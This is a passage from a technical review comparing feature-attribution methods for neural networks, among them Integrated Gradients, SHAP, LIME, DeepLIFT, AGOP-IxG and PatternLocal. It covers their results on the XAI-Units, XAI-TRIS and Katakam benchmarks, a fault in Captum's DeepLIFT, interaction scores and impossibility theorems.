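On interaction, the gradient-based methods no longer scored perfectly, and their errors rose to between 0.084 and 0.124. The error of sampled Shapley values barely changed, from 0.073 to 0.074. This fits the explanation in terms of switches. Training fixes the network's outputs only at the valid values of the yes-or-no feature. Shapley values depend on those outputs, while Integrated Gradients depends on how the network behaves between them.

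A low prediction error on AND is weak evidence that a network learned the rule. If each of the ten inputs is equally likely to be true or false, all ten are true in only one row out of 1,024. A network that always answered "false" would have a prediction error of about 0.004, hardly worse than the reported average of 0.001. Some of the trained networks may therefore never have learned AND. Attribution scores near zero would be faithful to those networks but would still count as errors.

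The results on meaningful zeros are even weaker. The networks' prediction error averaged 1.100 with a standard deviation of 2.022 over the five trials, so at least some networks learned the task poorly. The differences between most methods on this task are also much smaller than the variation between trials.

### The fault in Captum's DeepLIFT

One of the tests exposed an error in software that many researchers use. The test uses a classifier in which some features add the same amount to the score of every class. These features can't affect the predicted probabilities, because the softmax function, which converts class scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between the scores. If these features add $u$ to the scores of two classes, making them $a + u$ and $b + u$, the probabilities depend only on $a - b$.

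The correct attribution for a common feature is therefore zero, and the test measures the average squared attribution these features receive. Six of the seven method variants scored 0.000 on the handcrafted network. DeepLIFT scored 62.9, with a standard deviation of 80.5.

Lee and colleagues traced the problem to Captum's implementation. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the class scores before the softmax, then normalising the contributions by subtracting their average over all classes. A common feature contributes $u$ to every class, so subtracting the average leaves zero. Captum did the reverse of what they recommend, normalising when the user explained the probabilities but not when the user explained the class scores.

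| What DeepLIFT explains | Error |
|---|---|
| probabilities, with Captum's default settings | 62.9 |
| class scores, without normalisation | 0.991 |
| class scores, with normalisation | 0.000 |

The corrected result shows that the faulty settings, rather than DeepLIFT itself, caused the error on this test. The handcrafted networks were useful because DeepLIFT's error on the trained networks was only 0.002 with the same settings, so someone who tested only trained networks would probably have missed the fault. Published comparisons that used Captum's DeepLIFT to explain probabilities may have underestimated the method.

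### Interaction scores

A single score per feature has to divide any joint effect between the features involved. Interaction scores avoid this by giving joint effects their own entries. For two features, the pair's score is what remains after subtracting the effect of each feature alone:

$$\phi_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

Here $v(S)$ is again the output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. The scores separate behaviours that single-feature scores confuse.

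| Function | First feature alone | Second feature alone | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared saturation | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Cancellation | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Weight set by $c$, at $x = 2$ and $c = 1$ | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

XOR can now be distinguished from a function that ignores its inputs, and shared saturation from the product. The table also explains the disputed correct scores in *XAI-Units*. Adding the features in a particular order assigns the pair's score to the feature added last, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two. In the last row, the interaction test's order adds 4 to the score of $x$, the reverse order adds 4 to the score of $c$, and the Shapley value adds 2 to each.

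*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) extends this calculation to any number of features and to groups of up to $k$ features. With $k = 2$, a feature's own score is its effect when added alone to the baseline. A pair's score is the difference above, averaged over random orderings of the features, where the features that come before both members of the pair count as present. All the scores add up to the change in output. With $k = 1$, the method reduces to the ordinary Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey mention drug combinations and protein interactions as applications where joint effects are central.

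Integrated Hessians is the counterpart for Integrated Gradients. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) describes it as applying Integrated Gradients to itself. The Integrated Gradients score of feature 1 is a function of the input, so a second application can measure how much feature 2 contributes to that score. For $x_1x_2$, the first application gives feature 1 a score of $x_1x_2/2$. The second splits this score equally, assigning $x_1x_2/4$ to feature 1 itself and $x_1x_2/4$ to its interaction with feature 2. Feature 2's score splits the same way, so at (1, 1) each feature keeps ¼ and the two interaction terms add up to ½, whereas the Shapley–Taylor index gives the pair the full 1.

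Methods for scoring interactions therefore also disagree. The usual Shapley conditions determine a unique score for each feature but not for each interaction, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains. It obtains unique interaction scores by also requiring that the scores form the best approximation of the model by a polynomial of limited order. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with scores only for single features and pairs, the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair ⅓ and each feature 0, while Faith-Shap gives each pair ½ and each feature −⅙. Both sets of scores add up to 1, but both divide a three-way effect among terms that can't represent it. Adding scores for triples would solve the problem here, but the same problem would arise with four-way effects.

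The number of scores also grows quickly. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and 1,000 features have almost half a million pairs. Estimating all single and pair scores for 20 features by regression involves 210 coefficients, so 25 model runs would be far too few. Integrated Hessians needs second derivatives, which are zero on every flat piece of a ReLU network and undefined at the kinks, so the analyst must first replace the ReLUs with a smooth approximation. According to *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), Integrated Hessians covers only pairs.

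For most models, it takes less computation to calculate ordinary scores first and then examine a few suspicious pairs. Measuring a pair's joint effect relative to a baseline takes only four model runs: one with both features at their actual values, one with each feature alone, and one with neither. The other features can stay at their actual values, which measures the interaction in the context of the prediction instead of near the baseline. A large difference between a feature's occlusion score and its Shapley value helps identify which features to examine, since the two agree on additive models. This check can miss some interactions because positive and negative ones can offset each other.

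## Networks trained on linear and nonlinear tasks

A linear task is one in which a weighted sum of the features gives the right answer. A neural network can solve such a task without being a linear model, because training constrains its outputs much more tightly than its slopes. Suppose the target is $3x_1$ and a network learns $f(x) = 3x_1 + 0.1\sin(50x_2)$. Its output is always within 0.1 of the target, but its slope for $x_2$ varies between −5 and 5. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 \approx 1.005$ that slope is 5, so Input×Gradient scores $x_1$ at 3 and the irrelevant $x_2$ at about 5. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 3 and 0, because the positive and negative slopes for $x_2$ cancel along the line from the baseline to the input. Methods that always agree on a linear model can therefore disagree on an accurate network trained on a linear task.

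### Katakam's three tabular tasks

In *AGOP-IxG*, released in May 2026, Raj Kiran Gupta Katakam of the finance company Credit Karma tested five methods on networks trained on one linear and two nonlinear tasks. Each dataset has 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Every class has its own score, and the label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added.

| Task | Scores of the three classes | Irrelevant features | Network accuracy |
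|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | three weighted sums of $x_0$ to $x_4$ | 15 | 92.1% |
| Sparse nonlinear | $\sin x_0 + x_1^2$; $x_2x_3 + x_4$; $\cos(x_0 + x_1) + x_3^2$ | 15 | 85.1% |
| Interaction | $x_0x_1 + x_2$; $x_3x_4 + x_5$; $x_0x_3 + x_1x_4$ | 14 | 84.0% |

Katakam trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers on each task and repeated everything with four random seeds. Four of the five attribution methods are standard: Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, LIME with 1,000 altered copies per row, and a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT with 200 background rows. Katakam proposed the fifth, AGOP-IxG.

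AGOP stands for average gradient outer product. The method computes the gradient $g_i$ of the predicted class's score for each of the $n$ training rows and averages the outer products:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

Directions in which the score changes strongly for many rows have large eigenvalues in this matrix. The method drops every direction whose eigenvalue is no more than 1 per cent of the largest, which leaves a matrix $M_K$. For a new input with gradient $g$, the score of feature $j$ is

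$$\phi_j = (x_j - x_j')\,(g M_K)_j,$$

where the baseline $x'$ is the training mean. This is Input×Gradient with a filtered gradient.

The table gives each method's rank correlation with the correct scores, the share of its attribution that falls on irrelevant features, and its running time for 1,000 test rows.

| Method | Rank correlation: linear | Sparse | Interaction | Share on irrelevant features: linear | Sparse | Interaction | Seconds |
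|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 | 0.02–0.10 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 | 14–15 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 | 33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 | 2 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 | 0.01 |

LIME nearly matches AGOP-IxG on the linear task but ranks last on both nonlinear tasks. It has the highest top-$k$ precision on the linear task, 0.915 against 0.895 for AGOP-IxG, though both differences between the two methods are smaller than the variation between seeds. Katakam expected this pattern because a linear surrogate suits a linear task.

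Every method's rank correlation is lower on the nonlinear tasks, but part of the drop comes from the metric. The correct score is zero for every irrelevant feature, so those features tie for last place. A method that gives them different small scores breaks the ties, which lowers its correlation even if it ranks the relevant features perfectly. With five relevant features out of 20, such a method can reach at most 0.76. In the nonlinear tasks, each class's score uses only two to four features. If the correct scores there are also specific to the class, as they are in the linear task, the maximum is between 0.52 and 0.62 on the sparse task and between 0.62 and 0.70 on the interaction task.

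Measured against these ceilings, SHAP lost little or nothing on the sparse task, where it scored 0.511. LIME's decline is real, since its scores of 0.358 and 0.230 are far below the ceilings. Its attribution on the interaction task confirms the decline, with 63 per cent going to irrelevant features, compared with 70 per cent for a method that scored all features equally.

Rank correlation is also a poor measure of how well a method divides credit among the relevant features, because it mostly depends on whether the method ranks them above the irrelevant ones. On the linear task, a method that ranked the five relevant features above the other 15 but put those five in random order would still average a correlation of 0.74.

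### Irregular gradients on the linear task

Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same attributions on a linear model when they share a baseline, but on networks trained on the linear task their rank correlations were 0.521, 0.559 and 0.642, respectively. Different baselines cannot have caused the gap between Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, because Katakam standardised the features, so zero and the training mean are the same point.

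Katakam's explanation is that single gradients are noisy, and the results fit it. Input×Gradient, which uses one gradient, assigned 30 per cent of its attribution to irrelevant features. Integrated Gradients, which averages 50 gradients along a line, assigned them 25 per cent. The share was 16 per cent for SHAP, which averages over 200 background rows, and 17 per cent for LIME, which fits a model to 1,000 altered copies of the input. It was 7 per cent for AGOP-IxG, which filters each gradient through a matrix built from the whole training set.

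The noise in the attributions is less clearly an error, because the correct scores come from the formulas, not the networks. According to Katakam, the networks for the nonlinear tasks reached 100 per cent accuracy on their training rows. The noise added to the training labels made some of them wrong, so a network can only reach 100 per cent by memorising those errors, and the irrelevant features are an obvious way to tell the mislabelled rows apart. An attribution that gives these features some credit may therefore describe the network correctly.

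Katakam scored only the rows that the network classified correctly, reasoning that a network may use different features when it gets an answer wrong. But it may also do so when it gets an answer right. Changing an irrelevant feature and running the network again, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did with parts of birds, would show whether the network used that feature.

The formulas also contain information that isn't needed for classification. Suppose two classes have scores $x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$. Katakam's rule for the linear task gives $x_1$ all the credit for a prediction of the first class, but $x_1$ adds the same amount to both scores, so it never affects which class wins. A network with the scores $-x_2/2$ and $x_2/2$ would classify every row correctly, and a faithful attribution for that network would give all the credit to $x_2$. AGOP-IxG kept only two directions in the one linear-task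 run for which Katakam reports how many were kept. This is consistent with a network that learned only the differences between the classes, because three unrelated sets of weights span three directions, while their differences span two.

The same example shows a weakness of AGOP-IxG. If a model computes the scores $x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ exactly and predicts each class equally often, the filter changes the first class's gradient from (1, 0) to (1, ½). At the input (1, −1) with a baseline of zero, $x_2$ then gets a third of the absolute attribution for the first class, even though that class's score does not depend on $x_2$. The filter can also remove a direction that matters for only a few rows, and those rows are often the ones someone wants explained. The benchmark would not reveal either problem if the filtered attributions happened to be closer to the generating formula.

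AGOP-IxG therefore seems good at recovering the structure of a task from a noisy network. The evidence that it describes the network better than SHAP does is weak, and it comes from the method's inventor, who tested one type of network. The difference in speed is more certain. SHAP took about 33 milliseconds per row, so a million rows would take about nine hours, compared with less than two minutes for AGOP-IxG.

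### ROAR on two real datasets

Katakam also ran ROAR, the test that removes the highest-ranked features and retrains, on two real datasets. Adult Income has 45,222 people and 104 columns, and Credit Card Default has 30,000 cardholders and 23 features. For each method, Katakam averaged the scores over the training rows to get a single ranking, then set the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of features to their training means and trained a new network. The table shows the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features removed, where a lower value indicates a better ranking.

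| Method | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

All the methods score within 0.01 of each other on both datasets. On Adult Income, AGOP-IxG comes last, and the two methods with the lowest rank correlations on the linear task come first. Katakam attributes this to the difference between explaining single predictions and ranking features across a whole model, and concludes that the choice of method matters little for such a ranking.

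Removing features changed accuracy little, which left little room for the methods to differ. Since the curve covers removals from 0 to 50 per cent, doubling the area under it gives the average accuracy. On Adult Income this was between 78.8 and 80.1 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent before any removal. With four of the five methods, removing the top 5 to 10 per cent of features raised accuracy slightly, to about 82 per cent. Katakam suggests that the retrained networks switched to correlated features. If so, ROAR's usual problem with redundant features applies, and the near tie is only weak evidence that the methods rank features equally well.

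### XAI-TRIS

XAI-TRIS, an earlier benchmark, made a similar comparison with images. Clark and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *Machine Learning* in 2024. Its 64-by-64-pixel images contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, on a noisy background. A classifier has to tell two classes apart, and the correct attribution is the set of pixels the shapes occupy.

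| Task | Difference between the classes | Weight of the shapes, white / smoothed noise | Shape pixels before blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | a T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right | 0.03 / 0.02 | 512 |
| MULT | the same, but multiplied into the background | 0.64 / 0.04 | 512 |
| RIGID | a T or an L in any position and rotation | 0.575 / 0.375 | 64 |
| XOR | both shapes, with the same sign or opposite signs | 0.10 / 0.10 | 512 |

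LIN and MULT count both places where a shape could be, because an empty place is as informative as a full one.

The three backgrounds are white noise (in which pixels are independent), smoothed noise, and photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use the background next to a shape to subtract the noise inside the shape. Those background pixels are suppressor variables, and Clark and colleagues count any credit given to them as an error.

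They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network for all four tasks, and a linear classifier for LIN only. They then applied sixteen attribution methods, mostly with default settings. For comparison, they scored four maps that don't depend on the network: the outputs of two edge detectors, random numbers, and the image itself.

No method was best on every task. On LIN, most methods did about equally well on all three types of classifier. Scores varied more on the nonlinear tasks, and most methods did better on MULT, where the shapes stay in place, than on RIGID, where they move. LIME did badly on all the tasks, including the linear one. A likely reason is that Clark and colleagues used Captum's default settings, which make too few altered copies of each image to fit a surrogate with a coefficient for each of 4,096 pixels. LIME did better in their smaller version of the benchmark,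 where images have only 64 pixels.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend activation patterns to neural networks. For each neuron, they estimate from the training data which input pattern carries its signal, then pass the output back to the input using these patterns instead of the weights or together with them. Both methods did well on LIN and poorly on most nonlinear tasks, but Clark and colleagues report that they performed best of all methods on XOR. The methods therefore seem to depend more on the shapes having a fixed position than on linearity. In LIN and XOR, a pattern learned from many images has the same outline as the shapes in each one. In RIGID the shapes move, so no single learned pattern can match every image. The XOR result covers only the fully connected network, because the convolutional networks had trouble learning XOR in the software that these two methods required.

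An edge detector called the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on RIGID and XOR with smoothed noise, because the shapes have sharper edges than the smoothed background. The filter never uses the network, so its success shows that a map can score highly on this test by finding the shape, even if it doesn't describe the network. Losing to an edge detector is still a bad result for someone who wants to use attribution methods to locate the informative pixels.

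Two other differences complicate comparisons between the tasks. The shapes cover 12.5 per cent of the image in LIN and XOR but 1.6 per cent in RIGID, though blurring their edges enlarges both figures. An attribution spread evenly over the image would put a much smaller share on the shapes in RIGID, so part of the decline in that metric is due to the size of the shapes, not nonlinearity. Clark and colleagues also chose the weight of the shapes separately for each task so that classifiers reached at least 80 per cent accuracy. They acknowledge that this made the shapes in RIGID unusually easy to see.

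The second choice also affects the comparison of backgrounds. Most methods scored lower on smoothed noise than on white noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. But in every task except XOR, the shapes were also fainter on smoothed noise, which may also have lowered the scores. A later experiment by Gjølbye and colleagues removes this doubt for XOR. They kept the weight of the shapes at 0.2 and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. Every method's score fell except that of PatternLocal, their own method.

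### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues designed PatternLocal in 2025 to remove suppressors from explanations of single predictions. Like PatternNet, it builds on activation patterns, but it estimates a new pattern for every input.

The method first fits a linear surrogate around the input, as LIME or KernelSHAP does, which gives a list of weights $w$. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and computes the surrogate's output $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$ for each. Finally, it scores each feature by how it varies with that output:

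$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

The covariance and variance use the examples' weights, and the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the scores stable when few examples are nearby. Using the surrogate's output instead of the true label ties the scores to the model. For images, the method can use patches instead of single pixels, which reduces the number of examples it needs.

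Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with two signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a disturbance $d$, all independent:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

The label is the sign of $s_1s_2$, which a model can recover from $f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. If $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 2$ and $d = 1$, the input is (2, 1, 1). The gradient is then (2, 1, −1), so the suppressor $x_3$ gets a quarter of the absolute attribution. If $d$ has variance 1, the covariance of $x_3$ with the surrogate's output is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and PatternLocal's scores are then proportional to (2, 1, 0).

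Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for any weighting that depends only on distance from the input, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which change when nearby examples get more weight. If all three variables are standard normal and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are proportional to (11, 7, −2), and the suppressor gets 10 per cent of the attribution. With a narrower curve, its share rises back towards 25 per cent, because the features are almost uncorrelated within a small enough neighbourhood. The user therefore has to choose between a more local explanation and one that gives suppressors less attribution.

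In the XAI-TRIS experiments, Gjølbye and colleagues chose the neighbourhood width that best matched the known shapes on a validation set. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on XOR and RIGID, except that the edge detectors matched or beat it on RIGID with smoothed noise. The researchers also tuned the other methods where possible, but PatternLocal had four adjustable settings, LIME had one, and DeepLIFT and the gradient had none. Real data has no known shapes to tune against, so users should expect smaller gains.

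A second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. A convolutional network classified the three to five lesions in each scan as compact or irregular, and the correct attribution was the lesions' pixels. The table gives the earth mover's distance, which measures how far attribution would have to move to match the lesions. The last two columns are based only on scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. Lower values are better in every column.

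| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside lesions, all scores | Distance, high scores | Share outside lesions, high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

When all scores are included, PatternLocal did worse than the edge detectors and every other method except LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues blame the patches, which spread moderate scores over large areas, and argue that users look mainly at the highest scores. Among those, PatternLocal has the smallest distance, but only 17 per cent of its attribution falls on lesions, compared with 46 per cent for Integrated Gradients, whose results vary greatly from scan to scan. PatternLocal therefore places more of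 its high-scoring attribution outside the lesions, though closer to them. The scans do not support the paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods.

### More features and higher-order interactions

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) explained formulas directly, which avoided the question of what a network has learned. They generated 2,000 random formulas with 2 to 1,024 features, in which up to three features could interact. Each formula is a sum of terms, and the value of each term is its correct contribution.

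When a term contains several features, the comparison uses only their total score. For $\log(x_1x_4)$, for instance, this is the sum of the scores of $x_1$ and $x_4$, however a method divided the credit between them. If the two features also appear in other terms, the total covers those terms too. This avoids the arbitrary choice of order that affects the interaction and cancellation tests in *XAI-Units*, but it leaves the division of credit untested.

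Errors grew for all five methods with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. KernelSHAP had the smallest errors. The comparison is incomplete because some methods often failed to produce an explanation. KernelSHAP explained 91 per cent of the formulas and LIME only 39 per cent. Carmichael and Scheirer found that, among the large formulas, LIME succeeded only on the simpler ones, which made its errors appear to fall as the number of features grew.

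They also trained additive models on real data, some with smooth curves as terms and others with small neural networks. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP's average cosine distance from the correct contributions was at most 0.003, where 0 means the attributions are proportional to the correct contributions. LIME's was between 0.06 and 0.19 for the models with neural networks and between 0.71 and 0.95 for those with curves.

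Part of this gap arises because Carmichael and Scheirer compare contributions, which KernelSHAP estimates directly. They convert LIME's coefficients into contributions by multiplying them by the feature values, which is inaccurate on curved functions, as Input×Gradient is. KernelSHAP's scores are relative to an average output, so the researchers add the true average of each term back before comparing them.

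This adjustment also changes what KernelSHAP's errors on interactions mean. Exact Shapley values for a group of features that interact only with each other add up to the group's value minus its average. After the adjustment, they would match the correct total whatever the order of the interaction. The errors must therefore come from estimation, either because KernelSHAP sampled too few masks or because its background rows had a different average. The study is good evidence that KernelSHAP becomes harder to compute accurately as features and interactions multiply, but it does not show that Shapley values themselves fail.

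### Agreement and conflict between the rankings

The studies agree that interactions between features usually cause problems for attribution methods, while curved functions do not necessarily. In Carmichael and Scheirer's study, KernelSHAP was almost exact on curved additive models, but its errors grew with interactions. In Katakam's benchmark, SHAP came close to the ceiling on the sparse task but was well below it on the interaction task, where LIME fell furthest. XAI-TRIS reports a different problem, that some methods depend on the relevant features staying in the same place.

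They disagree most about LIME.

| Study | Features | LIME's result |
|---|---|---|
| Katakam, linear task | 20 | second of five in rank correlation |
| Katakam, nonlinear tasks | 20 | last of five in rank correlation |
| XAI-TRIS | 4,096 | poor on every task, including the linear one |
| Carmichael and Scheirer, tabular neural networks | 13 to about 20 | second to KernelSHAP |

These results depend mostly on how close the function is to linear and whether LIME has enough altered copies for the number of features. LIME fits a linear surrogate, which suits nearly linear functions and accounts for the difference between Katakam's tasks. Katakam used 1,000 copies for 20 features, and Carmichael and Scheirer used 5,000, while XAI-TRIS used the default settings for thousands of pixels. LIME's failure on the linear images therefore doesn't show that it fails on linear tasks in general.

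The rank of Integrated Gradients also varies between tasks. It was in the lower half on Katakam's linear task, narrowly first on Adult Income, and had the smallest distance on the brain scans when all scores counted. On the scans, Integrated Gradients scored every pixel, whereas some other methods, including LIME and PatternLocal, had to work with coarse patches. No method had that limitation on the tabular data, where methods that average over more rows had the advantage.

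The results for SHAP are harder to combine because the name covers different algorithms. Katakam used the DeepLIFT-based version, Carmichael and Scheirer used KernelSHAP, and Clark and colleagues tested several versions and found that most performed similarly. KernelSHAP's near-perfect scores on additive models are therefore weak evidence of how the DeepLIFT version handles a network that has memorised noise. Testing both versions on Katakam's networks, and comparing their attributions with correct scores from the formulas and from interventions, would separate errors in the attributions from differences between the network and its task.

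## Behaviour around one input: small changes and large changes

A feature can raise a model's output relative to the baseline even though a further increase would lower it. Suppose $f(x) = 4x - x^2$ gives the extra harvest from $x$ bags of fertiliser, and a farmer uses 3 bags. With a baseline of zero, the contribution is $f(3) - f(0) = +3$. The slope is $4 - 2x$, which is −2 at $x = 3$. The fertiliser has increased the harvest, but the harvest would be largest with 2 bags.

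Each score corresponds to a straight line through the model's output at $x = 3$. The gradient is the slope of the tangent. The contribution is the rise along the line from the baseline to the input, which has a slope of 1 and spans a distance of 3 in $x$. The table compares both lines with the model's output at other values of $x$.

| New value of $x$ | Actual change in output | Change along the tangent | Change along the line from the baseline |
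|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | −0.21 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | +4 | −2 |
| 0 | −3 | +6 | −3 |

The tangent is accurate for the small change, and the line from the baseline is exact when $x$ falls to zero. Each has the wrong sign for the other change, and neither is accurate in between.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing the two kinds of score separately. Multiplying the slope by the input doesn't remove the difference, since Input×Gradient gives −6 here and the contribution is +3. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise, doesn't remove it either, and gives −2 however much noise the analyst adds. Koenen and Wright found that, on their additive test problem, SmoothGrad varied less than the gradient but still gave every linear feature a score of about 1, whatever the feature's value.

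A change can also be large because it involves many features. Ancona and colleagues explained a network that reads handwritten digits, then set pixels to zero one at a time in order of their scores. Occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, Integrated Gradients' ranking had the larger effect. Occlusion can miss pixels that matter only as a group, as it missed the two smoke detectors. Ancona and colleagues also compared the summed scores of random groups of features with the effect of removing each group. For occlusion, the correlation fell steadily as the groups grew.

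### Eight methods as linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods all approximate the model with a linear function $g$ around one input. Each method returns the weights of the function that minimises an average loss:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

$\xi$ is a random alteration of the input $x$, $\mathbb{E}_\xi$ is the average over these alterations, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. Squared error compares their outputs on the altered input, while gradient matching compares their gradients with respect to $\xi$. The methods differ only in the loss and in the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs and how often each occurs.

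| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added to the input | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added to the input | gradient matching |
| Gradient | the same, as the noise shrinks to zero | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | the input times $\alpha$, for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |
| Input×Gradient | the same, as $\alpha$ approaches 1 | gradient matching |
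| LIME | random features set to zero, with more weight on copies near the input | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | squared error |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time set to zero | squared error |

C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds continuous noise instead of removing features.

Gradient matching leads to familiar formulas. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so matching it to a set of gradients means choosing one vector, and the vector with the smallest average squared distance to them is their mean. With Gaussian noise, that mean is the SmoothGrad score. In the fertiliser example, Integrated Gradients uses altered inputs $3\alpha$, for which the output is $12\alpha - 9\alpha^2$. The slope with respect to $\alpha$ is $12 - 18\alpha$, and its average between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ is 3, the Integrated Gradients score.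 As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the slope approaches −6, the Input×Gradient score.

The width of the neighbourhood can determine whether a feature appears to matter. In the earlier example $f(x) = 3x_1 + 0.1\sin(50x_2)$, at an input where the slope for $x_2$ is 5, SmoothGrad gives $x_2$ a score of about 4.4 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and almost zero if it is 0.1. Both scores are correct averages of the slope over their neighbourhoods.

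Han and colleagues tested the framework on life-expectancy and home-loan data. They explained 100 predictions with seven of the methods, first using Captum and then using their own linear fits. On a life-expectancy network, each method's Captum scores closely matched its linear fit. The gradient and SmoothGrad scores formed one cluster, and the scores from the other five methods formed a second. DeepLIFT and LRP do not fit the framework, because their scores can depend on how a network is wired.

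### The no free lunch theorem

A linear fit that is accurate in one neighbourhood can be badly wrong in another. Han and colleagues state this as a theorem. If a linear explanation has an error of at most $\epsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood of $x$, then its largest error in some other neighbourhood of $x$ is at least $d$, the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs.

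In the proof, the second neighbourhood is the straight line from $x$ to the input where the explanation's error is largest. The largest error on this line is therefore the explanation's largest error anywhere, which is at least $d$ because no linear function has a maximum error below $d$.

In the fertiliser example, with $x$ between 0 and 4, the linear function with the smallest maximum absolute error is the constant 2, which is off by at most 2. The tangent at $x = 3$ is off by at most 0.01 between $x = 2.9$ and $x = 3.1$, but by 9 at $x = 0$.

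The theorem places no limit on how far the second neighbourhood extends, so it doesn't show that a method fails on changes anyone cares about. It is also trivial for linear models, where $d$ is zero. In practice, nobody can identify the best explanation without first specifying a neighbourhood. The best linear explanation is then the one fitted to that neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by a principle they call model recovery. If the model is linear, the method should be able to return that model. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the weights $w_i$. The other five return $w_i x_i$ and fail. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three for continuous features, or Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient without the final multiplication by the input. For features with only two values, they recommend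 LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. They suggest designing a new fit for features with several discrete values, because none of the eight methods suits those.

This principle assumes a preference for sensitivity. On a linear model, $w_i x_i$ is the correct contribution relative to a zero baseline, so returning it is a failure only for someone who wanted the weights. Han and colleagues have a better argument against setting continuous features to zero, which is that doing so can miss the model's behaviour between zero and the input. For $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ at $x = 1$, the output is zero at both the input and the baseline, so the contribution is zero, even though the slope at the input is about −3.14.

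### Tests that favour similar methods

Tests of attribution methods also examine a neighbourhood of the input, which depends on how the test changes the features. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, counting a smaller change as better. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. They report consistent results for the highest-ranked features, other models and the second dataset.

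A test that sets features to zero is therefore good evidence about the effects of removing features, but weak evidence about small changes. The reverse holds for tests with small steps, such as the tabular part of the 2026 intervention benchmark, where the gradient ranked first. An evaluator can avoid accidentally favouring a method by matching the alteration to the intended use. If doctors will use the scores to judge a 5 per cent change in blood pressure, the test should change blood pressure by about 5 per cent.

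### The impossibility theorems

Users often take a positive contribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero contribution to mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that neither inference is reliable for a large class of methods. They consider two tasks. In recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better output. In spurious feature detection, a developer wants to know whether the output responds to a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

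The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness has its usual meaning, except that if the baseline is a whole dataset, the average output over the dataset replaces the output at the baseline. A method is linear here if, on an additive model, each feature gets the same score as it would in a model containing only that feature's term. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

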